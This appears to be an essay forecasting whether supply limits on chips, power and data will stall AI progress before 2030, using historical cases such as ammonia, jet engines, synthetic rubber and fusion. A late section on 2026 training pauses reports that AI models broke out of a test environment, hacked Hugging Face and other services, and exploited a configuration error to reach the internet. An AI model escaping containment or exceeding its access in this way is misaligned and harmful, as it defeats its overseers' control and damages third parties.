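Building more capacity would ease most of AI's limits before 2030, unlike computing's earlier limits. More factories and EUV machines would provide more AI chips, whereas no number of extra factories would have made a 2005 processor run at 10 gigahertz. The shortage of text is closer to the older limits, because nobody can simply build more of it.

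Like the earlier cases, AI has several possible replacements that already exist in some form. The move from larger pretraining runs to reasoning models also resembled the move from faster processors to multicore ones, since developers found another way to use more computing power when the old way disappointed. But the integrated circuit took about eight years to go from a working device to a substantial market, CMOS took around twenty, and EUV took more than thirty. New hardware still in the laboratory in 2026 is therefore unlikely to prevent a slowdown before 2030. Software changes can spread much faster, as they did after AlexNet.

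AI also can't rely on other industries to fund chip development as it once did. The researchers who built AlexNet could buy cheap, powerful chips because gamers had paid for their development. AI companies now buy most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and are the main reason to build more advanced factories, so further growth depends on what AI itself can earn.

The largest difference is speed. Moore's law required a doubling every two years, so a new method that doubled performance gave the industry two years to find the next one. When computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a doubling provides only nine months of growth, and at fourfold it provides six. Developers would have to find equally large improvements several times as often, or accept slower growth.

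## How other industries met a limit in supply or performance

An industry usually gets past a limit quickly only if a working replacement already exists. During the Second World War, the United States replaced most of its natural rubber within about two years, because German factories had been making synthetic rubber since 1937. Synthetic fertiliser and jet engines took 15 to 30 years from the first warnings to large-scale use. Airliners have not become faster since the 1960s, and fusion supplies no electricity after more than 70 years of research.

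### Theories of technological limits

In a 1986 book, the McKinsey consultant Richard Foster popularised the S-curve, which plots a technology's performance against the effort spent improving it. Performance rises slowly while engineers learn the basics, then quickly, and then levels off near a physical limit. A new technology starts lower, on its own curve, and eventually overtakes the old one. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, describes the same pattern in research, which yields the largest gains just after a breakthrough and then smaller and smaller gains until the next barrier.

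A common formula for the S-curve is:

performance = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, x is effort (or simply time), k sets the steepness and m is the midpoint. A forecaster most wants to know L, but early data provide almost no information about it. Suppose performance starts at 1 and at first roughly doubles every year. After three years it is 7.5 if the ceiling is 100 and 7.9 if the ceiling is 1,000. The difference becomes obvious only later. After seven years, performance is 56 with the lower ceiling and 114 with the higher one.

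*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives an example of an S-curve forecast that set the limit too low. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who has fitted many S-curves, estimated that internet use would level off at around 72% of the population. It has since reached about 92% in the United States. Fisher and Severini object that such a forecast assumes the limit it is supposed to explain.

The historian of technology Edward Constant used the term "presumptive anomaly" for a limit that engineers foresee from science while the present technology still works. Theory implies either that the technology will fail under future conditions or that something else would do much better. The leakage that ended the growth of clock speeds was a limit of this kind, and so is the shortage of text for pretraining.

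Another historian, Thomas Hughes, took the term "reverse salient" from military maps, where it means a part of the front line that has fallen behind the rest. In technology it is the component that holds back a whole system. Dedehayir (2009), in *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept*, writes that a bottleneck may need no attention as long as the system produces enough, but becomes a reverse salient once people want more than it allows.

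Hughes's main example was Thomas Edison's electricity network, which opened in New York in 1882. It used low-voltage direct current, which cost too much to send more than a short distance. Carrying the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current and wastes a hundredth as much energy in the same wire, but engineers had no cheap way to raise and lower the voltage of direct current. Edison tried a three-wire system, different arrangements of generators, and batteries, all of which helped somewhat. Alternating current solved the problem because a simple transformer can change its voltage, and by 1896 it was carrying power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo.

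Dedehayir, drawing on Hughes, writes that an industry needs a breakthrough when gradual improvements within the existing system can't correct the part that lags behind. This was the case with direct current in the 1890s. More factories would end the memory shortage of 2026, so it doesn't require a breakthrough.

### Steps instead of smooth curves

In *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis used performance data for 23 technologies to test whether technologies follow S-curves. The version they published in 2005 covered 14 technologies from four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. Most did not follow a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time, jumped, and then stayed flat again. The performance paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed, so a new technology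 didn't always start below the old one and end above it.

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) later based a forecasting model on such steps and waits. The model predicted performance better than Moore's law and several smooth curves did.

If this pattern is common, a few flat years are weak evidence that a technology has reached its ceiling. A company that mistakes a pause for the limit may cut its research, which then stops progress. Gans, an economist, treats the S-curve as the result of companies' choices about how much to explore, not as a fixed property of the technology. The 2005 study's sample is narrow, because all four markets were in electronics, where companies launch products in distinct generations.

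### Nitrogen for fertiliser

Plants need nitrogen in compounds they can absorb, called fixed nitrogen. Most of the air is nitrogen, but its atoms are bound in pairs so tightly that crops can't use them. In the 1890s much of the world's nitrogen fertiliser was sodium nitrate mined in the Chilean desert.

In September 1898 the chemist William Crookes, then president of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, warned that the wheat-eating countries would run out of new land for wheat by about 1931. He predicted that farmers would then need far more fertiliser to raise their yields, and would use up Chile's nitrate within decades. He called on chemists to fix nitrogen from the air. Henry Cavendish had already done so with electric sparks in the 1780s, and a Norwegian factory began selling fertiliser made this way in 1905. But the method used so much electricity that it was economical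 only near cheap hydropower.

The lasting solution was to combine nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Heat speeds up the reaction that makes ammonia but also breaks the ammonia apart again. In 1904 and 1905, Fritz Haber found that only about 0.01% of the gas became ammonia at about 1,000 °C and ordinary pressure. High pressure increases the yield because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two. Haber and Robert Le Rossignol used about 200 times atmospheric pressure, a catalyst that let them lower the temperature, and a loop that removed the ammonia and recirculated the remaining gas. If 8% of the gas reacts in each pass, 30 passes convert 92% of it. In July 1909 their apparatus made about 125 millilitres of liquid ammonia an hour.

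Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF needed four more years to turn this into a factory. Haber's catalyst, osmium, was far too rare, so they tested about 2,500 substances and settled on a form of iron. Hydrogen also made their steel reactors brittle until Bosch lined them with softer iron. The plant at Oppau opened in September 1913 and could make about 30 tonnes of ammonia a day. A year's output at that rate would contain some 9,000 tonnes of nitrogen, about 2% of the nitrogen Chile exported in 1913.

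The German government financed much of the expansion during the First World War, after Britain's blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, which it needed for explosives as well as fertilizer. Synthetic ammonia overtook Chilean nitrate worldwide only in the late 1920s, about 30 years after Crookes's warning.

Crookes had one piece of evidence like the argument from children's learning. By the late 1880s scientists knew that bacteria in the roots of peas and clover fix nitrogen at ordinary temperatures and pressures. This proved that an efficient process was possible, but the factories that Bosch built worked completely differently. A data-efficient AI model may likewise have little in common with a child's brain.

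### Jet engines

Piston engines had become a major bottleneck for more powerful aircraft by the late 1930s, according to *Innovation in civil jet aviation* (2006). Drag rises with the square of speed, so the power an aircraft needs rises roughly with the cube, and flying twice as fast takes eight times the power. The propeller also becomes inefficient when its tips approach the speed of sound. A tip moves forward with the aircraft and around in a circle at the same time:

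tip speed = √(forward speed² + rotation speed²)

The tips of a propeller 3.2 metres across that turns 1,400 times a minute circle the hub at 235 metres a second. When the aircraft flies at 200 metres a second, or 720 kilometres an hour, the tips move through the air at 308 metres a second, slightly faster than sound at an altitude of 9 kilometres. A better engine would not have removed this limit on propellers. The Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Gas Turbine Propulsion* explains that turboprops, in which a turbine drives a propeller, still lose performance at high speed for the same reason.

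Jet engines were Constant's main example of a presumptive anomaly. In the 1920s, propellers still worked well at the speeds aircraft flew. But aerodynamic theory implied that streamlined aircraft could fly close to the speed of sound, where propellers would fail. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany, neither of whom worked for a maker of piston engines, developed jet engines independently. Whittle applied for a patent in January 1930, and von Ohain's engine powered the first jet flight in August 1939.

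Britain granted a patent for a gas turbine in 1791, but early gas turbines used almost all their power to run their own compressors. Jet engines needed better compressors and metals that could survive the heat. The engines of Germany's first jet fighters still lasted only about 10 to 25 hours. Military pilots flew jets in combat in 1944, but airlines adopted them widely only after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958.

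The jet engine mainly sped up later progress in flight speed, and the first jets did not produce a sudden jump. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, a study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, finds that official records rose by an average of 16 miles an hour each year until the mid-1950s. A piston aircraft held the record of 469 miles an hour from April 1939, and a British jet reached 606 in November 1945. That gain of 137 miles an hour took 6.5 years and would have taken 8.6 at the average rate. The only record more than ten years ahead of the trend came in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2 was 19 years ahead. Records then rose by 129 miles an hour each year until 1965.

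Airlines also had to wait for longer runways and new maintenance methods. Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner explain the speed of such changes partly by the equipment and businesses around each technology, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What makes emerging technologies click*. Similarly, AI developers need software and networks that work with new chips.

### Synthetic rubber

The United States got more than 90% of its rubber from Southeast Asia, and Japan conquered most of the plantations between December 1941 and March 1942. American industry was using over 600,000 tons a year and had about a million tons in stock. It made only about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941, mostly special types unsuitable for ordinary tyres.

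By 1944 production of synthetic rubber had passed 700,000 tons a year. The US government spent about $700 million on some 50 plants, and the main companies agreed to share their patents and results. The government also reduced demand for rubber by rationing petrol and imposing a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, chiefly to make tyres last longer.

American chemists could start from an existing rubber instead of having to discover a new material in two years. The German company IG Farben had developed Buna S, a rubber made of about three parts butadiene and one part styrene, around 1930. Standard Oil of New Jersey had obtained rights to IG Farben's rubber patents, and American companies were already experimenting with similar rubbers. The hard part was making enough butadiene, which the new plants produced from grain alcohol and petroleum.

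The two-year figure also leaves out a long earlier effort. Germany ran short of rubber in the First World War and made about 2,500 tons of a poor substitute, which manufacturers abandoned when the war ended. A good synthetic tyre rubber reached large-scale production almost 30 years after that shortage.

A memory shortage is more like the American rubber shortage of 1942 than the nitrogen problem of 1898, because manufacturers already know how to make memory. But even with wartime powers, the United States took about two years to build factories that used known methods, and chip factories take at least that long.

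### Why airliners stopped getting faster

The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at more than 900. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, also cruises at about 900.

Drag makes it expensive to fly airliners faster. At around 85% of the speed of sound, the air passing over parts of the wings is already moving faster than sound. Shock waves form there, and drag rises steeply if the aircraft goes any faster. Better wings raised the speed at which this happens, but manufacturers used most of the improvement to save fuel.

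In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to 98% of the speed of sound. On a 5,600-kilometre flight from New York to London, flying 14% faster saves about 45 minutes. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills, and in late 2002 Boeing dropped the project in favour of the aircraft that became the 787.

Airliners stopped getting faster, but air travel continued to improve in other ways. New airliners in 2014 burned roughly 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than those of 1968, an average reduction of about 1.3% a year. Similarly, the best AI models could improve little while the cost of using them keeps falling. Forecasters therefore have to specify which measure they expect to stall.

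#### Concorde

Concorde showed that passengers could fly much faster. It entered service in January 1976, cruised at twice the speed of sound, and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. British Airways and Air France flew only 14 Concordes and retired the last in 2003. A Soviet rival, the Tupolev Tu-144, carried passengers for less than a year.

Cost limited supersonic passenger flight more than technical feasibility did. At cruising speed, Concorde's wings produced about seven times as much lift as drag, compared with around 17 times for a Boeing 747. Concorde also carried only about 100 people and used roughly four times as much fuel per passenger as the 747. In 1973, fuel prices rose sharply and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, a ban it began to reverse in 2025. High fuel costs and the ban left too few routes where enough passengers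 would pay the fare.

Engineers had therefore solved the speed problem, but airlines gave up the extra speed. An AI method that works but makes each answer several times more expensive could likewise be abandoned outside a few valuable uses. Reasoning models also made answers more expensive, but their wide use suggests customers value better answers more than airline passengers valued speed.

### Fusion power

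Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. On Earth this requires heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees. Physicists in several countries began trying to build reactors in the early 1950s. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion within two decades.

The usual measure of progress in fusion is the product of the fuel's density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, the best results in tokamaks, which confine the fuel in a ring with magnets, rose more than a thousandfold on this measure. In 1997 the JET tokamak in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Progress then nearly stopped because the next step required a much larger machine.

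Designers of tokamaks, a type of fusion reactor, predict how well a larger one will hold its heat by fitting a formula to results from smaller ones, much as AI developers do with scaling laws. The formula gave governments reason to build ITER, a huge international tokamak in France. They signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start operating the reactor in 2016. A 2024 schedule puts the start of research in 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel in 2039. The predicted gain from scale may be real, but researchers will have waited decades to find out. Edelman and Ho worry about a mild form of this problem in AI, in which each larger investment takes longer to complete.

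Physics clearly made fusion difficult, since early researchers greatly underestimated how fast the fuel would lose heat. Money also mattered. A 1976 American plan projected a demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005 if budgets rose, but none if they stayed near their 1976 level. Budgets never rose as much as the plan required, and cheap coal, gas and conventional nuclear power gave governments little reason to hurry. Nobody can tell how much sooner fusion would have worked with more money.

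Laser fusion has also advanced. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. The result was a scientific breakthrough, but the technology was still far from supplying power.

### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, is the most systematic attempt to count sudden advances in technology. The researchers compared each new record with the trend before it:

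size of jump in years = (gain since last record / old yearly gain) − years since last record

For example, suppose a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so it counts as a jump of 95 years.

One study looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends. Twelve of them, or 32%, had at least one jump that stood out clearly from a well-defined trend and equaled more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events caused all of these jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the discovery of a material that superconducts at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

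The 32% is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2019) looked for trends likely to contain jumps, and describes its selection as "heavily skewed" towards large ones. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a later estimate, started from a list of 50 technologies and found 12 with a big jump. If a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the share would be 4 in 50, or 8%.

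The type of measure also matters. Large jumps, robust or not, occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, such as how much cotton a worker could process in a day. Broad measures of AI capability resemble the second group, so smaller and more gradual changes seem more likely in them, though six trends is a small sample.

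Some record-breaking jumps in performance had little practical value. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the Great Eastern, a British ship that weighed about five times as much as any before it. Its owners never filled its holds, and shipbuilders took around 40 years to exceed its size on many measures. Other jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aircraft got faster and flew farther each year, but could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when their range became long enough. They were then about four times as fast as the best ships. Gradual gains in AI could likewise have a sudden effect once models become reliable enough to do a whole job.

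A breakthrough that keeps AI development from stalling can be far smaller than the jumps AI Impacts counted, so it should be more likely than these frequencies indicate. The smallest jumps counted were worth at least ten years of past progress, and the large ones at least 100. Reasoning models gave perhaps one to two years' worth and still counted as a breakthrough.

### Comparing the cases fairly

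Historians write more about successful replacements than about failures. Suppose 100 industries met a limit and 40 found a replacement within 20 years. If books describe 80% of those successes but only 20% of the failures, a reader will find 32 successes and 12 failures, and conclude that the success rate was 73% instead of 40%. The few cases here can't correct for this bias, so they show what can happen but don't give a reliable success rate.

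The starting date is also easy to choose in hindsight. Crookes's speech is famous because chemists later solved the nitrogen problem he described, and few people remember warnings that led to nothing. Haber's experiment came 11 years after the speech, the first factory came after 15, and ammonia overtook Chilean nitrate after about 30. A fair comparison across industries has to choose the start and end dates by the same rule, for instance from the first detailed warning until the replacement supplies a large part of the market.

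Some solutions came before the old supply or technology had reached its limit. Chemists developed ammonia synthesis while Chile's nitrate exports were still growing, roughly doubling between 1900 and 1913. Engineers designed jets before propellers had reached their limit. Ayres finds that inventors usually worked for years or decades on a barrier that people had long recognised. A shortage can attract money and attention, as it did for American rubber, but work that starts only when supply runs out will probably be too late to prevent a slowdown.

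Governments at war also paid for nitrogen plants, jet engines and synthetic rubber when private buyers might not have. AI companies would need either similar support or customers willing to pay for a replacement while it was still worse or more expensive than the existing technology.

The table shows the time from when engineers or governments recognised each limit to when the replacement was in large-scale use. Most of the dates are approximate.

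| Limit | Recognised | Replacement at scale | Years between | Did the replacement already exist in a laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of direct-current supply | About 1882 | Alternating current, about 1896 | 14 | Partly; early transformers |
| Chilean nitrate | 1898 | Synthetic ammonia, late 1920s | About 30 | No; only the electric-spark method |
| Speed of propeller aircraft | Late 1920s | Jets, 1944 in combat and 1958 in airlines | 15 to 30 | No; only inefficient gas turbines |
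| American natural rubber supply | 1942 | Synthetic rubber, 1944 | 2 | Yes; in factories in Germany |
| Airliner speed | About 1960 | None; airlines flew only 14 Concordes | None | Yes; military aircraft flew faster than sound |
| Heat loss in fusion reactors | 1950s | None by 2026 | 70 so far | Partly; experiments but no power station |

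## Combining the evidence into a forecast

The illustrative inputs below give about a 10% chance that a supply-driven slowdown beginning by 2030 causes a capability plateau, and about a 6% chance that it does so and no breakthrough follows within five years. Other defensible inputs give anything from under 1% to 28%, mostly because researchers disagree about how much progress in methods depends on growing compute.

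### What forecasters have published

Few published forecasts give the probability of a stall. Most describe what happens if present trends continue, or estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, and they depend on different conditions.

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI extrapolates compute assuming that investment keeps growing. It declines to predict when AI will match a skilled person at any cognitive task, because nobody knows how much more compute that would take or whether it would also require new algorithms. By May 2026, Epoch AI doubted that investment could keep growing fast enough for more than a few years unless AI transformed the economy.

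In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030. They include four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, for what AI could do in that year:

- **Progress stalls.** AI quickly does tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of help.
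- **Progress slows.** AI is a useful assistant that can work through longer tasks and correct some of its own errors.
- **Progress continues.** AI does many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks.

The stall in the OECD's scenario begins after 2025, but the best models have improved a great deal since then. Even if METR's time horizon doubled only every 14 months, the slower rate calculated earlier, it would reach a month of work by mid-2030. A model with that horizon would succeed on half of month-long tasks, which is much less than doing a professional's job, so a slowdown to that rate fits the second scenario better than the third.

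The report also cites a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting many kinds of events. The institute asked whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The question is about acceleration, so a low probability doesn't imply a stall.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate the work of AI developers. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the AI Futures Project compared three ways of estimating the date, which gave similar results. The simplest assumes that the speed-up AI gives to programmers, minus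 one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo puts the present speed-up at 2-fold, the doubling time at 5 months and the speed-up from an automated coder at 20-fold:

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.04-fold, roughly his lower bound, the date would be early 2030. If slower growth in compute made the doubling time four times as long, the date would be late 2033.

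These forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, so a government that slowed them down would not prove the forecasts wrong. The group's newest update, from November, is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which suggests that its dates have moved earlier again.

Toby Ord, by contrast, wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* in February 2026 that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and then perhaps tenfold again. After that, he expected scaling to matter maybe half as much as it had.

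He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times the compute. But that relation held while models were improving quickly, so it isn't enough by itself to predict when progress will slow.

Ord's *Broad Timelines* gives a separate forecast for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong.

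| Forecaster | Date | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Investment keeps growing | Largest models of 2030 use 1,000 times the compute of 2025's |
| OECD | 2026 | None | Four scenarios for 2030, all plausible |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Cited in February 2026 | None | Six years' progress in two: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Development as fast as is feasible | Automated coder: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
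| Ord, on the pace of progress | February 2026 | No major new way to scale | Appreciable slowing from 2027 |
| Ord, on transformative AI | 2026 | None | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |

Ord's forecast of slower progress and Halstead's forecast of an automated coder could both come true, because progress could slow in 2027 and still produce one by 2030.

### Whether AI needs a new idea anyway

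Some researchers think present methods will fall short no matter how many chips developers can buy. Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the field had left the age of scaling and returned to one of "wonder and discovery". But the essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which quotes him, calls it premature to declare that larger models no longer help.

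Many researchers share LeCun's doubt. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Such opinions can change quickly. Ord cites surveys of thousands of researchers in which the predicted time until machines would outperform people at every task fell by about 30% between 2022 and 2023.

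These views are about whether AI will reach human level, not whether its progress will plateau. Models could keep improving at programming and mathematics for years without learning on the job as people do, so LeCun could be right even if the Epoch Capabilities Index never levels off. His argument would be relevant to a stall only if the missing abilities also stopped progress on the tasks that models already do.

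### Why the years to 2030 might matter most

Some forecasters think that transformative AI is unusually likely to arrive in the years up to about 2030, because compute can't keep growing this fast for much longer. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 10% chance of producing it. If compute grows fourfold a year and better methods make it three times as effective, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. That is 1.08 tenfold increases, which gives a yearly chance of about 11%. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year and progress in methods slows in proportion, there are only 0.32 tenfold increases a year, and the yearly chance falls to about 3%. Four years at the faster pace would then raise effective compute as much as almost 14 years at the slower one.

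*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, makes a similar calculation. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so it would take another 20 to 25 years to match the six years of growth that followed ChatGPT's release.

Kokotajlo's forecast has this shape too, though the effect is milder. In a distribution that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks arrives by January 2029, 35% for the four years after that, and 13% for the next four. If it hasn't arrived by January 2029, he therefore gives it a 49% chance (35/72) of arriving within the next four years. If it hasn't arrived by January 2033, that chance falls to 35% (13/37).

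One objection is that inputs other than spending keep growing. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* notes that better algorithms provide about a threefold gain a year and better hardware 1.4-fold. Together they would provide a tenfold gain every 1.6 years, or 58% of the old pace in the example above, even if AI's share of the economy stopped rising. This estimate assumes that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year while compute grew only 1.4-fold, which is the point in dispute.

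The assumption that each tenfold step has an equal chance is also hard to defend. If transformative AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, its arrival may depend more on the number of researchers and the years they work than on compute. If AI takes over much of AI research, later steps could come faster than earlier ones.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't imply that most of the probability falls before 2030. Ord puts half of his probability after 2038. He accepts that governments should prepare especially for an early arrival, when they would be least ready, but warns that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take longer to produce results.

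### A chain of three questions

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a lasting stall by multiplying the answers to three questions:

1. Does frontier developers' compute growth fall below twofold a year by 2030?
2. If so, do better methods fail to make up enough of the difference to prevent a plateau?
3. If there is a plateau, do five years pass without a breakthrough?

The second question needs the phrase "enough of the difference" because methods will almost certainly not make up the whole difference, but a partial offset can still prevent a plateau.

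The middle estimate for the first question is 50%. Lithography could limit growth in computing power sales to about 1.5-fold from 2028 or 2029, and by then frontier developers may have little compute left to take from others. Faster EUV machines or a larger share for AI could delay this until after 2030.

For the second question, the answer depends on how far growth falls:

| If growth is below twofold | Chance of this | Chance of a plateau | Product |
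|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold to 2-fold | 70% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 1.1-fold to 1.4-fold | 20% | 45% | 9% |
| Almost none, for instance after a war over Taiwan | 10% | 75% | 7.5% |

The total is 20%. The first row is low because none of the three models of algorithmic progress compared earlier produces a plateau at 1.5-fold growth.

To estimate the chance of no breakthrough in the next five years, we can count the Transformer of 2017 and the reasoning models of 2024 as two breakthroughs in nine years. If breakthroughs arrive at random at that rate, that chance is e^(−5 × 2/9), or 33%. If scarce compute halves the rate, the chance is 57%, and if it cuts the rate to a quarter, the chance is 76%. Two events are very little evidence, and a forecaster who also counted mixture of experts or better training data would get lower chances of no breakthrough.

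All of these inputs are illustrative. The last column changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values:

| Question | Low | Middle | High | Range of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth falls below twofold | 30% | 50% | 75% | 4% to 9% |
| Methods fail to prevent a plateau | 5% | 20% | 50% | 1.5% to 15% |
| No breakthrough within five years | 35% | 60% | 75% | 3.5% to 7.5% |
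| All three together | 0.5% | 6% | 28% | |

The second input, whether algorithmic progress needs growing compute, changes the answer tenfold, while the others change it only about twofold. Better evidence on that input would therefore improve the forecast more than better estimates of chip supply.

The 6% includes some plateaus that new supply could end before a breakthrough does. If new supply ended a third of all those plateaus, the chance of a plateau that only a breakthrough could end would be 4%.

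### Mistakes that distort the estimate

A forecast can mistakenly count the same gain twice. The 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power already includes better chips, since it is the product of 1.7-fold growth in spending and a 1.49-fold gain in computing power per dollar. Multiplying by 1.49 again would give 3.7-fold growth and hide most of the coming slowdown. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include better data, so a forecast that uses them doesn't need a separate gain for data. Four-bit training can also be counted twice, as faster hardware and as a better method.

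The chances of a plateau and of no breakthrough should not be treated as independent, because both may depend on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. Suppose it is equally likely to rely on compute heavily or hardly at all. In the first case, let the chance of a plateau be 35% and the chance of no breakthrough 65%. In the second, let the chance of a plateau be 5% and the chance of no breakthrough 35%. The overall chance of no breakthrough is then 50%, but it rises to 61% if there is a plateau, because a plateau is more likely when progress relies heavily on compute. That is why the middle input above is 60%. The link would be even stronger if a plateau also drove away investors who pay for research.

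Scores on a nearly solved test level off even if models keep improving, so a plateau can be mistaken for a stall. Scores could also keep rising while progress in other work slows. Ord points out that reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, and that developers can raise scores by spending more on inference.

A forecaster can mistake a decision to slow AI for a supply shortage. Regulators, investors and developers can all slow AI while factories still have chips to sell. In an investment bust, compute growth could easily fall below twofold, but recovery would require new funding rather than a new technology. Regulation can also create a real shortage, as when Texas stopped connecting data centres to its grid, but a later decision can end the shortage.

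### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice in 2026, both times for reasons unrelated to supply. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training. When OpenAI announced the pause in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller runs continued.

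In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after the company had fixed the flaws and barred internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause lasted 11 days.

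OpenAI still had its chips, electricity and money during both pauses. Someone who looked only at its largest training runs could have mistaken the gap for a shortage, but the work resumed once the company was satisfied with its security. The two pauses add up to about 25 days. At a rate of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, stopping all progress for that long would have set OpenAI back by about one point, too little to notice. The longer hold on the largest runs may have set it back more.

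A much longer pause could make AI capabilities plateau. In November the AI Futures Project published a proposal to pace frontier AI by reallocating compute. Under such a policy, frontier training could slow sharply while chip sales kept growing. A forecast of supply limits should leave such cases out, and a forecast of overall AI progress should add them separately.

### What to watch

The readings below are rough thresholds for raising or lowering the 6% estimate.

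| Indicator | Recent reading | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of new chips sold | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Under 2-fold for a year once Rubin sales are in the data | 2.5-fold or more through 2028 |
| Large cloud companies' capital spending | Growing 70% a year | Growth under 35% | Another year of 70% |
| OpenAI's power capacity | 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 | Under 8.5 at the end of 2027 | 12 or more at the end of 2027 |
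| ASML's EUV plans | 85 machines in 2027, 110 in 2028 | Delays or cancelled orders | Firm plans for 150 or more in 2029 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index record | Rising 15 to 19 points a year | Under 5 points a year for two years | 12 or more a year while frontier compute grows less than 2-fold |
| Hourly rent of an AI chip | Rose about 30% in early 2026 | Rising while chip sales slow | Falling while chip sales keep growing |

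The threshold for capital spending is twofold growth in compute divided by the 1.49-fold gain in compute per dollar. The threshold for OpenAI starts from outside forecasts, cited by Epoch AI, that the company will have 5 to 6 gigawatts of power at the end of 2026. If compute per watt improves 1.28-fold a year, OpenAI would need 1.56 times as much power, or about 8.5 gigawatts, to double its compute in 2027.

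A continued rise in the Epoch index after growth in frontier compute slows would be the most useful evidence, because it bears directly on the second question. Nobody can observe that until the slowdown begins, probably in 2028 or later.

Chip rental prices help identify the cause of a slowdown. If chip sales slow while rental prices rise, buyers want more chips than factories can make. If both sales and rental prices fall, demand or funding has weakened, and factories could supply more as soon as buyers returned.
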